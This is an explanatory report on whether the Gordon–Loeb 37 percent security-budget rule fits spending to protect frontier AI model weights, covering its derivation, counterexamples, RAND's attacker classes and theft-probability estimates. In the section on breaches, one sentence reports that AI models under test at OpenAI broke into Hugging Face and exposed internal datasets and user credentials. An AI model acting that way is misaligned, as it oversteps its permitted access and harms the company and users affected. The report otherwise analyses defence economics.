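# Does the Gordon–Loeb 37 percent rule apply to the security of frontier AI model weights?

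## The Gordon–Loeb model and the problem of protecting model weights

The Gordon–Loeb model is an economic model of how much a firm should spend to protect its information. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). The paper showed that, for two broad families of assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the firm should expect if it spends nothing more. The exact figure is 1/e, where e is 2.718..., and security managers often treat it as a rule of thumb.

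Companies that train the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models, face an unusual version of the same budgeting problem. Much of what they have paid for ends up in one set of files, the model weights, and anyone who copies those files can run the model. Does the 37 percent rule tell such a developer how much to spend to keep its weights from being copied?

### What a thief gets with a copy

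Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to the research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

A copy of the weights is enough because it contains the results of training, which takes expensive computing power, data and extensive algorithmic refinement. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, which many more employees know and which an attacker might infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model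 without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights, but it has lost exclusive control and cannot get it back. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A competitor can also try to copy a model without access to its files. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In extraction, it tries to work out the weights themselves from the answers. RAND lists both among its 38 attack methods, separately from hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. In 2024 it rated both as unlikely to succeed for anyone but a top state, but warned that this could change very rapidly.

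The difference between distillation and weight theft matters for a security budget because each has its own probability of success, remedies and loss. Someone who trains an imitation on a model's outputs uses the same access as paying customers, so vetting staff and locking down networks do little to stop them, and they still have to pay for training. Distillation indirectly affects the loss from theft, since weights are worth less to a thief who could get most of the same ability by querying the model.

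### The model in symbols

Gordon and Loeb describe one firm with one body of information and a single decision, how much to add to its security. Three numbers characterise the information:

- λ (lambda) is the money the firm loses if a breach happens. For weights this is the loss given theft.
- t is the threat probability, the chance that someone attempts a breach in the period considered.
- v is the vulnerability, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.

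The expected loss is the product of the three, vtλ. The model assumes the firm cannot change t, so Gordon and Loeb combine t and λ into a single term, L = tλ, and the expected loss becomes vL.

The firm then chooses z, the dollars of added security spending. The breach function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb ask only a few things of it. With no added spending, S equals v. More spending always lowers S, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm picks the z that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

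(v − S(z, v))L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the amount spent. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Spending can never prevent more than the whole expected loss, vL, so the best z is always below vL. The tighter limit of 37 percent needs further assumptions about the shape of S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has a design file whose theft would cost it $10 million. The chance of an attempt this year is 50 percent, and an attempt would succeed 40 percent of the time. Then L is $5 million and the expected loss is $2 million. Suppose also that the breach function is S = v/(1 + 2z), with z in millions of dollars, so that the first $500,000 spent on security halves the chance of success.

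| Added spending (z) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (S) | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| $0.25m | 26.7% | $0.67m | $0.42m |
| $0.50m | 20% | $1.00m | $0.50m |
| $0.74m | 16.1% | $1.19m | $0.45m |
| $1.00m | 13.3% | $1.33m | $0.33m |
| $2.00m | 8% | $1.60m | −$0.40m |

The best budget is $0.5 million, a quarter of the expected loss. Spending more would make the file safer, but each extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. At this budget, an attempt still has a one in five chance of succeeding, and under the Gordon–Loeb model the firm should accept that risk. This is easy to accept for a design file, but harder for some of the things a stolen frontier model might do.

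In one respect, weights fit the Gordon–Loeb model better than most information does, because "one body of information" is a fair description of a set of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object, with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

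Other simplifications look harder to justify. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat whose probability does not depend on the defence, and a risk-neutral firm, which judges gambles only by their average outcome. They also exclude catastrophic losses from the model. Their remark that a second breach adds no further loss holds if the first thief publishes the weights, but much less well if the first thief is a government that keeps them to itself, because a second thief would then do further damage.

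### What the 37 percent refers to

The 37 percent applies to the expected loss, which can be far smaller than the value of the asset, but people who quote the rule often apply it to the asset's value. In the example, the ceiling is 37 percent of the $2 million expected loss, or $0.74 million. Taking 37 percent of the $10 million at stake would give $3.7 million, almost twice the entire expected loss. To set a security budget, a developer therefore needs t and v as well as an estimate of what its weights are worth, and t and v are much harder to estimate.

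A related mistake is to mix notation from two sources. In the 2002 paper, L already includes the threat probability, t. In the later practical guide *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), L is the full loss from a breach and v is the overall probability that a breach occurs, with no separate t. Either convention works if used consistently, but combining the 2002 v with the 2016 L leaves t out of the calculation. In the example, that would double the expected loss to $4 million.

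The 37 percent figure is the upper limit on the best budget, as a share of expected loss, for both families of breach functions. It is not a recommended level of spending, and the best budget is usually well below it. For breach functions of the kind used in the example, the maximum is 25 percent. The example reaches that maximum by design, and the same firm would spend a smaller share if its loss were larger or smaller. Gordon and Loeb give a numerical case in which the best budget is $41,421, or 20.7 percent of the expected loss.

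The right amount can also be zero, when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss. In an example Gordon and Loeb work out for their second family, with L at $400,000, the firm should add nothing if its vulnerability is below roughly 10 percent, because the information is already safe, or above roughly 70 percent, because protection is too expensive for what it achieves. A manager who routinely budgeted 37 percent of expected loss would overspend by the whole amount in both situations.

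Finally, z is added spending. The firm measures v with its present guards, software and staff in place, and the ceiling limits only what it spends on top of them. Dividing a developer's total security budget by its expected loss therefore doesn't test whether it follows the rule. A company could spend a great deal on security every year, have a small remaining expected loss because of that spending, and still be consistent with the model. Gordon and Loeb add that their result depends critically on this existing base, because it lets them assume that new measures have no fixed costs of their own. That assumption is plausible for another analyst or monitoring tool, but much less so for a new isolated data centre, where the company pays most of the cost before it gets any protection.

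### How the rule is used today

Active Cyber (2026), a cybersecurity website, reports that the Gordon–Loeb model has more than 2,100 citations on Google Scholar, with more in 2025 than in any earlier year. Gordon presented it to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2007 as a way to increase private investment in security, and in 2017 the Council of Better Business Bureaus recommended it to small firms as a useful guide. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) links it to the guidelines of the US standards agency NIST, which many organisations already follow. These facts are good evidence of the model's influence, but they give little indication of whether firms that respect the ceiling do better than firms that ignore it.

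*Investing in Cybersecurity* reduces the Gordon–Loeb model to four steps: estimate the loss for each body of information, estimate the chance of a breach, combine the two in a grid of expected losses, and add money wherever the next increment prevents more loss than it costs. Its example is an imaginary maker of household appliances, with possible losses from $20 million to $100 million, breach chances from 20 to 80 percent, and spending added $1 million at a time. No cell of the grid gets more than $4 million. One cell that gets this amount has an expected loss of $60 million, so its best budget is under 7 percent of the expected loss. The last step matters most, but, as the guide acknowledges, there is no absolute procedure for finding out how productive the next million will be.

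The most recent restatement is "Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective", a 2026 paper by Gordon, Loeb and their Maryland colleague Lei Zhou in *Transactions on Engineering and Computing Sciences*. The Smith School of Business, in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), says it applies the model to threats that AI has made more frequent and more damaging. Optimal spending should still generally not exceed 37 percent of expected loss, which the paper defines as the probability of a successful attack times the potential loss.

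Most of the new material concerns eight obstacles to setting a budget. Several apply with particular force to model weights, including extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach, the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses, and harm that spills over to customers and suppliers. Because the Gordon–Loeb model is static, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou advise firms to deal with the uncertainty by updating the inputs as they learn more. They also suggest that firms count the costs that fall on others, including costs to national security, so that they invest closer to what would be best for society.

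In the school's account, AI matters because it strengthens attackers, whether they target a bank, a hospital or an AI company. Nobody appears to have published work applying the Gordon–Loeb model to AI model weights. Any such calculation is therefore illustrative, and no more reliable than its inputs, which come from work done for other purposes.

### Attackers and defences on RAND's scale

The most useful of that work is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Both t and v depend on who is trying to steal the weights, and the report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that should stop most attacks by the class with the same number.

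| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
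| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the top cyber powers | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The scale is still in use. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced its definitions, renamed the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5, and created a parallel set of levels for research know-how.

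The budgets in the definitions each cover one operation and exclude the infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. According to RAND, such a state pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of developing the capability, so an attack by a state can be cheaper than its sophistication suggests. RAND also estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such attacks can be routine. The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the levels below it, and RAND's experts agreed much less about what the most capable states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do.

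The Gordon–Loeb model is awkward to apply here because its single v has to represent vulnerability to all five classes of attacker. A developer at SL3 has a low vulnerability to a criminal gang and possibly a very high one to a foreign intelligence service, and spending another million dollars may greatly reduce the first but barely change the second.

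## How the 37 percent ceiling is derived, and which breach functions break it

The 37 percent ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function, S(z, v), not on what the information is or who wants to steal it. This function describes how fast the chance of a successful attempt falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for two families of functions and left open whether it holds more widely. Later work has mostly settled this. A simple condition guarantees the ceiling, and for some breach functions that don't meet it, the best budget is 50, 80 or nearly 100 percent of the expected loss.

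### The condition for the best budget

Gordon and Loeb label their requirements for S as A1, A2 and A3. A1 is that information nobody can breach, with v = 0, remains safe at any level of spending. A2 and A3 are the conditions given earlier: S starts at v (A2), and spending lowers it with diminishing returns, towards zero but never all the way (A3). A3 also requires S to be smooth, so that the firm can find its best budget with calculus. Write S_z for the change in S per extra dollar, which is negative, and S_zz for the rate at which S_z itself changes, which is positive because returns diminish. The net benefit, (v − S)L − z, peaks where

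−S_z L = 1

This equation expresses the earlier rule that the next dollar should prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. Under A3, the left side keeps shrinking as spending rises, so the equation has at most one solution. If it has none, the best budget is zero.

The best budget is ẑ, and the "share" is that budget as a fraction of expected loss, ẑ/(vL). The symbol x stands for the expected loss that the first dollar of added spending prevents. In the earlier example of the $10 million design file, x is 4 because the first dollar prevents $4 of expected loss.

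### The two original classes

The first family, class I, is

S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Both α and β measure how productive security spending is. Putting this function into the condition for the best budget gives αβvL/(αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, and solving for z gives

ẑ = ((αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

For this class x = αβvL, so the share is β(x^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/x. It is zero at x = 1, rises to a peak and then falls. The peak lies at x = ((β+1)/β)^(β+1), where the share equals

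(β/(β+1))^(β+1)

The peak is 25 percent for β = 1, 29.6 percent for β = 2 and 35.0 percent for β = 10. As β grows, the peak approaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent, without reaching it.

A footnote in the 2002 paper contains the case mentioned earlier, in which the best budget is $41,421, or 20.7 percent of the expected loss. The footnote gives the vulnerability as 0.52, but the figures fit 0.5. With β = 1, α = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and v = 0.5, x is 2, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best budget is (√2 − 1)/0.00001 = $41,421. With v = 0.52, the best budget would be about $44,200, or 21.3 percent of an expected loss of $208,000.

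Class II is

S = v^(αz+1)

Here every dollar multiplies the breach chance by the same factor, v^α, so the chance decays exponentially as spending rises. The first dollar prevents x = −αvL ln v. At the best budget v^(αẑ) = 1/x, which means that spending has cut the breach chance to 1/x of its initial level, and the share is

ln(x)/x

This peaks at x = e, where it equals 1/e. Gordon and Loeb state their result as a strict inequality, but a class II firm with x = e reaches the ceiling.

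These two classes are still standard. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend the model to attacks that come in bursts, such as after someone discovers a software flaw. They keep A1 to A3 for the breach function and present both classes, with the 1/e bound, as the starting point.

### A proof that covers many more functions

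Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, independently proved that the ceiling holds for any breach function that is log-convex in spending, as both classes are. Log-convex means that the logarithm of S is a convex function of z, so each further dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk.

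This is stricter than A3. A3 says that each dollar removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last. Log-convexity says that it also removes no larger a fraction of what is left. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives a test for smooth functions:

S_zz S/(S_z)² ≥ 1

For class I, the left side is 1 + 1/β, which always satisfies the condition. For class II, it is exactly 1, which is the borderline case.

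Lelarge's proof is short. Let Ŝ be the breach chance that remains at the best budget.

1. At the best budget S_z = −1/L, so the logarithm of S has slope −1/(LŜ) there.
2. A convex curve never dips below its tangent. Following the tangent at ẑ back to zero spending, where S = v, gives ln v ≥ ln Ŝ + ẑ/(LŜ).
3. Call the last term u, so that u = ẑ/(LŜ). Then v ≥ Ŝe^u.
4. The share ẑ/(vL) equals uŜ/v, which by step 3 is at most u·e^(−u).
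5. The expression u·e^(−u) is largest at u = 1, where it equals 1/e.

The quantity u is spending divided by the expected loss that remains after the spending. A firm at the ceiling has u = 1, so it spends as much as it still expects to lose, and 1/e of the initial breach chance, more than a third, remains. For every $100 of initial expected loss, such a firm spends $36.80, still expects to lose $36.80 and is $26.40 better off than if it had spent nothing.

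The same inequality also limits how much a firm should spend on a deep cut in risk. If the best budget leaves a fraction r of the initial breach probability, step 3 implies that the budget is at most r·ln(1/r) times the expected loss. A firm that optimally cuts its risk to a tenth therefore spends no more than 23 percent of its expected loss, and one that optimally cuts it to a hundredth spends no more than 4.6 percent. If a hundredfold reduction would cost a firm with a log-convex breach function 30 percent of its expected loss, the firm should settle for a smaller reduction.

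### Why security spending might be log-convex

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a firm can choose among many protections, each of which has a price and cuts the chance of a breach by some factor. If the protections work independently, an attacker has to get past all of them, and the factors multiply. The firm then buys the best-value protections first.

For instance, one measure might stop half of all attempts, and another, at the same price, might stop a fifth of those that get past the first. Buying the stronger one first cuts the breach chance from v to 0.5v, removing 50 percent of the risk. Adding the second cuts it to 0.4v, removing 20 percent of what remains. A firm that buys in order of value for money will see these percentages fall, as log-convexity requires. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the same idea in assuming that rational decision makers choose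 the most beneficial investments first.

The argument assumes that protections are independent, can be bought in any order, and can be bought in fractions. Lelarge uses the last assumption to turn the steps of separate purchases into a smooth curve. Without it, the 37 percent ceiling can fail. If the only measure on offer is indivisible and removes 90 percent of the risk, it is worth buying at any price below 90 percent of the expected loss.

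Log-convexity also partly solves the problem of using a single v to represent every attacker from amateurs to leading states. The sum of log-convex functions is log-convex. So if the chance of success is log-convex in spending for each attacker class, and the losses from the different classes add up, the ceiling holds for the total, even if a dollar does far more against criminals than against an intelligence service. The ceiling may fail if, for some important class of attacker, early spending achieves almost nothing and later spending achieves a lot.

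Gordon and Loeb find that the ceiling still holds for class I when security spending cannot remove part of the vulnerability, so that the breach function levels off above zero.

### A large loss does not break the ceiling

With a fixed breach function from either of the original classes, the best share falls towards zero as x grows. Because x is proportional to L, the large loss at stake with model weights does not by itself break the rule. The table shows the best share and the fraction of the initial breach chance that remains.

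| Expected loss the first dollar prevents (x) | Class I (β = 1): best share | Class I: breach chance left | Class II: best share | Class II: breach chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $2 | 20.7% | 70.7% | 34.7% | 50% |
| $4 | 25.0% | 50% | 34.7% | 25% |
| $10 | 21.6% | 31.6% | 23.0% | 10% |
| $100 | 9.0% | 10% | 4.6% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

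The budget in dollars keeps rising with the loss, but much more slowly. It grows roughly with the square root of L for class I with β = 1, and with the logarithm of L for class II.

This holds for every breach function that satisfies A1 to A3, whether or not it is log-convex. Each dollar in the second half of the best budget prevents at least a dollar of expected loss, since otherwise the firm would have stopped earlier. That half therefore costs no more than the expected loss remaining at the halfway point. As L grows, the best budget grows without limit, so the breach probability at the halfway point goes to zero, and so does half the budget as a share of vL.

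An enormous potential loss is therefore not enough reason for a developer to spend more than 37 percent of its expected loss. One possible reason is that S does not stay fixed, because more valuable weights attract attackers who try harder. Another is that the breach function has a shape to which the ceiling does not apply, and the loss is large enough to justify the spending but not so large that the spending is only a small fraction of it.

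### Diminishing returns are not enough

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered the question that the original paper had left open. Jan Willemson, a researcher at the Estonian company Cybernetica, considered the function

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and S = 0 from b onwards

Here b is the sum that removes the threat completely. Up to that point, the function has diminishing returns in the sense of A3, but each additional dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk. With k = 3, the first tenth of b lowers the breach probability from 100 to 72.9 percent of v, a fall of 27.1 points. The sixth tenth lowers it from 12.5 to 6.4 percent of v, a fall of 6.1 points that removes 49 percent of the remaining risk. The ninth tenth removes 87.5 percent of what is left.

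The largest possible share for this function is

((k − 1)/k)^(k−1)

and it occurs when the firm spends b/k. This expression is above 1/e for every k greater than 1. Willemson needed k above 2 to keep S_zz continuous at b, and so concluded that the original assumptions allow shares of up to 50 percent. He then dropped the continuity requirement, let k fall towards 1 and obtained shares close to 100 percent.

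A function that reaches zero does not strictly satisfy A3, so Willemson also showed how to repair it by cutting the curve somewhere after the best budget but before b, and attaching a smooth tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The best budget stays the same because it lies before the cut. The repair also works for k between 1 and 2, where the only problem with S_zz is at b, which the cut removes. The original assumptions therefore allow shares arbitrarily close to 100 percent without being relaxed. The only ceiling that A1 to A3 support by themselves is that a firm should never spend as much as its entire expected loss.

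The two original classes and Willemson's function form a single sequence, ordered by the test for log-convexity.

| Breach function | S_zz S/(S_z)² | Largest share of expected loss | Breach chance left at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I, β = 1 | 2.0 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Class I, β = 2 | 1.5 | 29.6% | 44.4% |
| Class I, β = 10 | 1.1 | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| Class II | 1.0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Willemson, k = 10 | 0.9 | 38.7% | 34.9% |
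| Willemson, k = 3 | 0.67 | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| Willemson, k = 2 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Willemson, k = 1.1 | 0.09 | 78.7% | 7.2% |

The function in the last row is close to a straight line, so every dollar prevents about the same amount of expected loss until little of that loss remains. If that amount is slightly more than a dollar, the firm should keep spending almost to that point, but its net benefit will be small.

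*Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts, citing Willemson's work, that the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold. It also tells practitioners that the rule follows from diminishing returns on security investment. That explanation is incomplete, because Willemson's function has diminishing returns and still breaks the rule. A security manager therefore cannot tell whether the rule applies by checking only for diminishing returns.

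### S-shaped functions

The earliest counterexamples came from Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger, also in 2006. He dropped the requirement of diminishing returns and looked at breach functions of several shapes, including a logistic or S-shaped one. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), writes it as

S = v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1))

where φ sets the scale of spending and γ sets how slow the start is. When γ is below one half, the breach chance falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which violates A3. In their review of this literature, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, note that with such shapes the best budget can jump abruptly as a firm's vulnerability changes, and can exceed 37 percent of expected loss.

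The jump can be large. With γ = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, spending a quarter of the sum that would halve the chance of a breach lowers that chance by only 2 percent. Spending half the sum lowers it by 8 percent, and spending twice the sum lowers it by 99 percent. A firm with a small expected loss should spend nothing, because getting past the unproductive early stretch would cost more than it saves. As the expected loss grows, it reaches a point at which a large budget just breaks even, and the best budget jumps from zero to 84 percent of the expected loss.

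Beyond that point the share falls again, to 61 percent when the expected loss is one and a half times the break-even level, 48 percent at twice that level, 34 percent at three times and 12 percent at ten times. So this function breaks the ceiling only when the expected loss is between the break-even level and a little under three times that level. Below that range the firm should spend nothing, and above it the 37 percent ceiling holds, even though the function is far from log-convex.

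Lelarge's proof shows that log-convexity is sufficient for the 37 percent result. It is not necessary, either for a particular firm or for a whole breach function, although Krutilla and colleagues describe it as such. In Class I with β = 1, for example, the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, so the curve could violate log-convexity slightly over a short stretch and the share would still stay well below 37 percent at every level of loss. When log-convexity fails, the ceiling is no longer guaranteed, and the developer has to calculate its best budget directly.

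### Fixed costs and long-lived equipment

Fixed costs are the simplest way to break the ceiling, and Gordon and Loeb identified the effect themselves. If the firm must pay a sum F before any further spending has an effect, each dollar after F prevents as much loss as it would without the fixed cost, so the best variable budget, ẑ, does not change. Total spending is then F + ẑ, and its share of the expected loss, vL, rises by F/(vL).

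The firm should pay the fixed cost F only if the net benefit of the variable spending exceeds it. Otherwise, the best budget is zero. For a class II firm at x = e, that net benefit is 26.4 percent of expected loss, so F can be as high as 26.4 percent and the total budget as high as 63.2 percent. More productive variable spending can justify a larger F. At x = 100, the variable spending ẑ is only 4.6 percent of expected loss, but it would justify a fixed cost of up to 94 percent.

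Since F does not grow with the loss, F/(vL) shrinks as the loss grows. If a facility's fixed cost is half of one developer's expected loss, the same facility costs a twentieth of the expected loss of a developer with ten times as much at stake, whose spending may be far below the ceiling.

Gordon and Loeb leave out fixed costs and also treat S as smooth, but they concede that real security investments often come in discrete pieces. They call the smooth curve a reasonable first approach because firms can often spread spending over small increments and can undo some investments by dismissing staff or selling equipment. This describes much ordinary security spending fairly well, but it applies less well to a specialised facility that has no other use.

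Spending on long-lived equipment can also appear to exceed the ceiling without doing so. The original model covers a single period, and Krutilla and colleagues extend it to security assets that last for years. In their version, which uses class I functions, the firm builds up a stock of assets K that loses a fraction δ of its value each year, and the firm's money could earn a return r elsewhere. The firm should add to the stock until the last dollar of assets prevents r + δ dollars of expected loss a year.

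The ceiling applies to the yearly cost of holding the assets, (r + δ)K, rather than to their purchase price. The two are equal in the original model, which is the special case r + δ = 1, in which, for instance, everything the firm buys is worthless after a year. With a 10 percent return and 25 percent depreciation, the yearly cost is 35 percent of the stock, so the stock could be worth up to about 105 percent of one year's expected loss without breaking the rule. Anyone who compares the price of a new secure facility with a single year's expected loss can therefore wrongly conclude that the spending breaks the rule.

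### What the failures have in common

In every real failure of the ceiling, early spending removes a much smaller fraction of the remaining risk than later spending does. With a fixed cost, early spending removes no risk, and with an S-shaped function it removes a little. With Willemson's function, early spending reduces risk by the most percentage points, but later spending removes a much larger fraction of what remains.

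This pattern can arise when there are several routes to the same target. If a building has two unguarded doors, posting a guard at one does little to stop a thief, who can use the other. Adding a second guard, who costs no more and is no better trained, then removes most of the risk. Lelarge's argument for log-convexity assumes that the thief has to get past both guards, so it does not apply here. The firm cannot avoid the problem by hiring the more effective guard first, because neither is effective alone.

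There is little evidence about which breach function real security spending follows. The support for class II comes from a 2005 study of email viruses at Japanese firms, in which Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura found that class II fitted better than class I. Willemson points out that they compared only these two families, so another might have fitted better still, and that several different functions could produce the ratio they measured. Both families are log-convex, so comparing them could not have revealed a threshold. He also objects that class II implies no amount of money can lower the chance of a breach when v = 1, which is hard to believe of any real defence.

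A 2016 review by Scott Farrow and Jules Szanton, which Krutilla and colleagues summarise, treats the form of the breach function as an empirical question and says many candidates could push the best budget above 37 percent. For model weights, the form depends on whether each defence against the strongest attackers helps on its own or only once most of the others are in place.

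## Estimating the chance that weights are stolen, and how far spending lowers it

Nobody appears to have measured the threat probability, the vulnerability or the breach function for model weights. A developer can estimate them from the few publicly recorded incidents and from expert judgments about attackers and defences, but only as rough ranges, which are widest for attacks by states.

### Leaks, thefts and other breaches

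The two known cases in which weights of this quality got out, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024, were leaks. Meta had given its model to selected researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, and each seems to have spread from someone with legitimate access. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how well a developer's own servers would resist a break-in.

Intruders have also taken things other than secret frontier model weights from technology companies. RAND mentions Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that reached trade secrets at Google and other large American companies, and the theft of Microsoft source code by the hacker group Lapsus$. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, Hugging Face warned that the breach had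 exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a frontier developer and copying its weights.

### What a record without thefts can prove

Suppose every developer has the same yearly chance p of losing its weights to a thief, and that the years are independent. The chance that n developer-years pass without a theft is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

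p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, a round number chosen for illustration. With no thefts in that time, the upper limit on the chance of theft is 13.9 percent per developer per year. The true rate could be far lower, but the record is also consistent with one theft per developer every seven years or so.

This calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a fraction d of thefts do, the record limits p × d, and the limit on p is 1/d times as high.

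| Developer-years without a known theft | Every theft becomes public | Half do | A quarter do | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 51.8% | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% | 55.6% | no limit |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 23.3% | 58.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.8% | 29.5% |

For thefts by states, d may be very low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If fewer than about 14 percent of thefts become public, 20 developer-years without a publicly known theft are compatible with any rate of theft. A criminal gang that demands a ransom or sells its copy is much more likely to be noticed, so the record is better evidence about criminals than about intelligence services.

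The evidence is weaker still because most intrusions by the groups known as advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. If a theft typically takes two years to discover, only the first two of the four years count, and the limit rises to 26 percent. Counting the two leaks as thefts would also raise the limit, to 28 percent for two events in 20 developer-years. Weights are a more attractive target in 2026 than they were in 2023, so assuming a constant p probably understates the current risk.

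A developer that needs a single estimate instead of a limit could use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by assuming that every value of p is equally likely, and after n years without a theft it estimates p as 1/(n + 2), which is 4.5 percent after 20 years. Much of that figure comes from the starting assumption.

The record provides evidence about the chance of a successful theft, tv, and the expected loss is that chance multiplied by the loss given theft. If every theft became public, the 13.9 percent limit on this chance would mean that the 37 percent rule caps spending at no more than 5.1 percent of the loss given theft. To estimate what added spending would achieve, however, the developer has to consider each attacker separately, because the same defence works very differently against each of them.

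### How often attackers try

For amateurs and opportunistic professionals, t is close to 1, because they attack indiscriminately and any well-known company can expect attempts every year. It is harder to judge whether a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee will go after the weights in particular.

States have ample capacity for cyberattacks, so the chance that one targets a particular developer depends on how high that developer ranks among its possible targets. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which fits a *Washington Post* report it cites that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a state runs 100 such operations a year and aims an average of one in 1,000 at a particular developer, the chance of at least one attempt in the year is 9.5 percent. At one in 200 it is 39 percent, and at one in 50 it is 87 percent.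 No public source establishes the actual share.

Even the most capable states carry out only a handful of OC5 operations, so the threat probability depends on whether a government considers one company's weights among its few most important targets.

### RAND's judgments of what attackers can do

The most detailed public evidence on vulnerability is RAND's assessment of 38 attack methods. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, industry security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They included a method if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

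The experts then judged how likely each attacker class is to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The researchers showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. The final scores are rough averages, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

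Counting the scores shows how much the attacker classes differ.

| Attacker class | Methods with the lowest score (up to 20%) | Methods scored 2 or 3 (20–60%) | Methods scored 4 or 5 (above 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 23 | 13 | 2 |
| OC3: syndicates and insiders | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 0 | 9 | 29 |

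An opportunistic professional usually succeeds at two methods: tricking employees and attacking software that the victim has failed to update. Syndicates and insiders also usually succeed at bribery, extortion and attacks through suppliers. A top-priority state operation gets the highest score on all five methods involving human agents, including placing a candidate in a job at the company, and scores 4 even on an armed break-in.

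These scores are not values of v, for three reasons. They apply to an average technology company at SL1, and a frontier developer should be better protected. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score also covers a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of success than the score indicates.

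RAND also gives two different descriptions of whose chance the scores measure. The note under the table refers to an arbitrary member of the class, while the guide to interpreting the scores refers to the member most capable of that attack. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both a disgruntled employee and a world-renowned hacking group.

RAND expects its assessments to err on the low side, because states develop methods that outsiders discover only years later. It also warns that weights would be much harder to protect than its scores indicate if a company's own government used its powers against domestic firms.

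### From single steps to a vulnerability

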